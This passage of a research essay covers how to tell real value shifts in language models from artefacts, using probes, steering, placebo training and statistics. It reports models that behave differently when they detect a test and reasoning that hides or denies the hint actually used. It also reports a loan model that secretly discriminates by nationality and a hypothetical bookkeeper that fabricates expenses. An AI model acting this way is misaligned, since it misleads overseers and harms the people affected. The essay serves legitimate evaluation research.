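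In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that six open models can tell tests from real use. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and checked whether it could separate real conversations from benchmark questions. In each model's best layer, the probe rated a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random real conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the probe did worse than guessing in some layers, and benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in subject and style.

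A grading model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and the probe hardly predicted which replies showed it. Counting remarks about tests would therefore miss most of whatever the probe detects. In the larger Olmo 3 model, the rate of such remarks also rose with reasoning training, from 3.8% after preference training to 6.1% in the finished reasoning model, so a before-and-after comparison may mix a change in values with a change in test recognition.

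The best check is to hide the choice in ordinary work. A researcher could ask both versions of the bookkeeping model whether they should return an overpayment, and separately give each a month of invoices that includes one. If the versions differ only on the direct question, test awareness is a likely explanation, though better knowledge of the expected answer would produce the same pattern. Removing obvious signs of a test from the direct question helps to distinguish these two explanations.

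### Experiments that isolate the training

A matched baseline shows that something changed during training, but not what caused it. A placebo, as in medicine, can help identify the cause. One copy of the model trains on worked mathematics solutions. Another trains for equally long on text of the same length and style but without reasoning, such as descriptions of the problems without solutions. If harmful answers rise by 9 points in the first copy and by 6 in the second, only 3 points are due to the reasoning. Yan and colleagues' copying control was a step in this direction, though with much shorter answers. Repeating both kinds of training several times would also show how much the results vary by chance.

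Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used a control that was closer to a placebo. They trained base models on survey questions with answers typical of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions from all one group to all the other. An even mix teaches the same task in the same format without favouring either side, and most models trained on one ended up close to neutral. The leanings of models trained on uneven mixes must therefore have come from the opinions in their data.

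#### Unfamiliar situations

The same study tested the models on questions whose content had not appeared in training. Their answers still moved towards the favoured group, but less than on the questions they had seen. Such a test helps to distinguish a disposition from memorised answers. For the bookkeeping model, researchers could invent a trading station where customers pay in oxygen credits and sometimes pay twice. No textbook states the expected verdict, which makes it harder for the model to repeat, but a capable model can still work it out from similar cases.

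#### Persistence under further training

A disposition that disappears after a little unrelated training is weaker evidence of a value shift than one that survives. Liu and colleagues gave a Llama model different political leanings and then tried to remove them. Supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of answers removed the leanings regardless of the starting point, but direct preference optimisation on an even mixture left them little changed.

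Models with the same leaning could also differ in how firmly they held it. In one comparison, the researchers tried to override the models' answers while questioning them. Models that had favoured Republican answers since their first stage of training changed 2% of their answers. Those that started neutral and acquired the same leaning later changed 10%, and those that stayed neutral changed 58%. Persistence isn't enough to identify a value, though, because a habit such as writing long answers can also be hard to remove.

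#### Choices with a cost to the task

A model gives up nothing by making a recommendation, so a better test puts a value in conflict with the task the model is trying to complete. Suppose the bookkeeping model can finish the accounts only by inventing an expense, and its instructions say that unfinished accounts lose points. Researchers can vary the loss to find how large it must be before the model cheats. If an earlier version kept the books honest for losses of up to 10 points and a later version only for losses of up to 2, the later version gives honesty less weight relative to completing the task. Researchers also need a control choice, such as whether the model will lose the same points to use the shop's preferred date format. If the loss it accepts for the format has fallen just as far, the newer model probably gives more weight to points in general, and the result is weak evidence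 of a change in honesty in particular.

#### Corrections for many comparisons

A study that tests many models and traits will find some apparent shifts by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.0025. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

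p_k ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

and accepts it and all the smaller ones. If the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.019 and 0.030, and the others are above 0.05, Bonferroni accepts only the first and Benjamini–Hochberg the first two. Without a correction, all four would count as findings.

Testing only a few models can also produce a false pattern. In the audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues first saw a strong trade-off between two benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. When they included 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

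### What stated reasons leave out

A model's chain of thought may not show why the model changed its verdict. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts a 2023 study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues added text to the prompt to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers moved towards the suggestion, but their reasoning never mentioned it. In later cases, reasoning models denied seeing a hint while using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues also found misleading reasoning on realistic prompts with no planted bias.

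*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, tracked a bias as training created it. A small Qwen model wrote an analysis of each loan application and then recommended approval or rejection. Researchers rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, its decisions on 2,000 new applications matched the applicant's nationality about 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the model treated a $1,090 gap between income and expenses as a minor concern for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American.

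The written analysis still influenced the decision. When the researchers kept the analysis but swapped the nationality in the application, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so nationality had mostly affected the recommendation through the analysis. A commenter on *Do models say what they learn?* suspects that longer training would have removed the analysis's influence, because using the nationality directly is more reliable. The model was also an ordinary assistant that had probably learned not to justify loan decisions by nationality. Models with more reasoning training might state such a reason more often.

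The loan model's values, in the practical sense, changed completely while its stated reasons remained respectable. The opposite also happens. Madur's models changed their ethical labels more often than their verdicts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests that the high-minded moral language of many models may be a surface effect of alignment training. Stated reasons are therefore a good source of hypotheses about a shift, but researchers have to test each one by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the decision changes.

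Stated values also don't reliably predict behavior. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the two in 4,941 scenarios and found that models often wrote dialogue that conflicted with the values they had endorsed, even when they reasoned first. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that questionnaire answers corresponded only modestly to choices in scenarios, for both humans and models.

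### What internal evidence adds

A model's internal activity may reveal a change in values that its stated reasons hide. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five moral concerns from psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For each concern, they used about 200 scenarios to find a direction in the model's internal activity. They used breaches of mere convention as a control, so that the directions wouldn't simply represent rule-breaking.

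The researchers then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. All five directions separated the posts in all seven base models, though often with much overlap. Later training strengthened some directions and weakened others. For example, the direction for care became clearer in Llama 3.1 8B, while all five became less clear in the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

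#### Why a probe alone does not show a value

A probe can show that a model distinguishes two things without showing which it favours. A swindler has to recognise trust to exploit it, and a model that writes both sermons and crime novels needs to represent right and wrong for both. The base models in the study had moral directions before they had learned to behave as assistants. Zhu and colleagues' retrained models still recognised harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them.

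A probe's reading can also change because the probe no longer fits the model, since training may move the direction that represents a concept. Heidari and colleagues found that, in the smaller Olmo 3 model, the base model's direction for test awareness had a cosine similarity of only 0.72 with the direction after supervised fine-tuning. Researchers therefore need to fit a new probe to each version and compare it with random directions and with concepts that shouldn't have changed.

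#### Steering as a causal test

To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction *v* to its activity *h*:

h′ = h + αv

If the direction matters, a larger α should have a larger effect, and a negative α should have the opposite effect. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, Yu and colleagues found that answers to a questionnaire about moral values rose or fell roughly in proportion to the steering. Steering also changed answers about political ideology, so its effects weren't limited to one questionnaire. Small amounts of steering left the models' general knowledge intact, which makes it unlikely that the effects came from confusion.

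Even this result doesn't show that the model has a value. The questionnaire measures only a model's answers, and pushing activity in a certain direction shows that the direction *can* affect an answer, but not that it normally does. In Heidari and colleagues' results, for example, the probe hardly predicted which replies would mention a test, but steering along the probe's direction made such replies more common.

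Stronger evidence comes from undoing the change that training made. If a model has become dishonest, researchers can find the direction in which training shifted its internal activations and shift them back. The model should then behave honestly again, even in situations the researchers didn't use to find the direction, while shifting the activations in a random direction should not have this effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did something similar when they subtracted the "toxic persona" from their misaligned models.

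### From a pattern of results to a diagnosis

The four levels at which a value can be read become more informative together:

| Wording | Verdict | Conduct | Internal evidence | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reasons or labels | As before | As before | As before | Surface change |
| More refusals or unreadable replies | As before where both versions answer | As before | Harm still recognised | Refusal habit or answer format |
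| More polished | Closer to the expected answer, mainly in familiar cases | As before | Moral concepts perhaps clearer | Better knowledge of the expected answer |
| Mentions a different goal | Changes only when the goal is unstated | Changes only when the goal is unstated | As before | Different reading of the task |
| As before | As before | Same aims, better results; no gap when both get the same help | As before for moral concepts | Expression effect |
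| May mention a test | Differs between obvious and hidden tests | Differs between tests and ordinary work | Steering test awareness changes the behaviour | Awareness of being tested |
| As before | As before | Gives up the value at a lower cost than before | Harm recognised but less closely linked to action | Changed priorities, and probably a value shift |
| May or may not change | Changes in every wording and in new cases | Changes in ordinary work, even at a cost | Undoing the internal change restores the old conduct | Value shift |

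Several causes can act at once, so a real result may fit more than one row. For example, extra training might make the bookkeeping model both refuse more questions and become more willing to keep overpayments. Researchers who measure only verdicts can't distinguish the last two rows from better knowledge of the expected answer or awareness of being tested, no matter how many questions they ask.

### Whether models have stable values to shift

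Some researchers doubt that there is anything stable to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' answers to a survey of cultural values varied greatly when only the order of the scale or the required form of reply changed. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' preferences depended on the order of the options and were sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The value ladders of Ajayi and colleagues also showed many inconsistencies. If small changes of format can alter answers this much, a difference between two versions of a model may be noise.

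Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues make the most detailed case for this doubt in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). They had five models choose between countries or outcomes, either with no further context or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The context changed the choices far more than paraphrasing did. The median change in the rate at which models would trade one outcome for another was a factor of 2.47. With a change of that size, a model that values one life in one region as much as two in another could, in a different context, value it as much as about five, or less than one.

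Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, changed its ranking of countries with the context most often, and the small Llama 3.1 8B did so least often. Saim and Jiang found the reverse for emotional words, so which models are more stable seems to depend on what changes. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a reported preference describes a model in a particular context and isn't a fixed property of the model.

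The same results are evidence against the strong sceptical view that the answers are arbitrary. Outcomes from different categories kept the same broad order in every context. The models also shifted in the same way, with all five favouring richer countries more when given no context and poorer ones more in video scripts. If the answers were random, the models wouldn't agree like this, and steering wouldn't change the answers in proportion to its strength.

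A stable value can also produce different answers in different situations. Someone who is blunt with friends and tactful with clients has a stable disposition, although no single level of bluntness describes it. The people in Sauter and Schirmer's survey also changed their verdicts with the circumstances, and few people would conclude that they had no values. The word "value" can refer only to measured behaviour and internal representations, as it does in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026).

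A single score can't establish a shift, so researchers should compare a model's answers context by context. Suppose a model favours honesty in 40%, 55% and 70% of cases in three contexts before training, and in 50%, 65% and 80% afterwards. The two ranges overlap, but honesty has risen by 10 points in each context, which is good evidence of a change if repeated runs confirm it. If the later figures are instead 70%, 55% and 40%, the average is unchanged, but the model now favours honesty most in the context where it used to favour it least.
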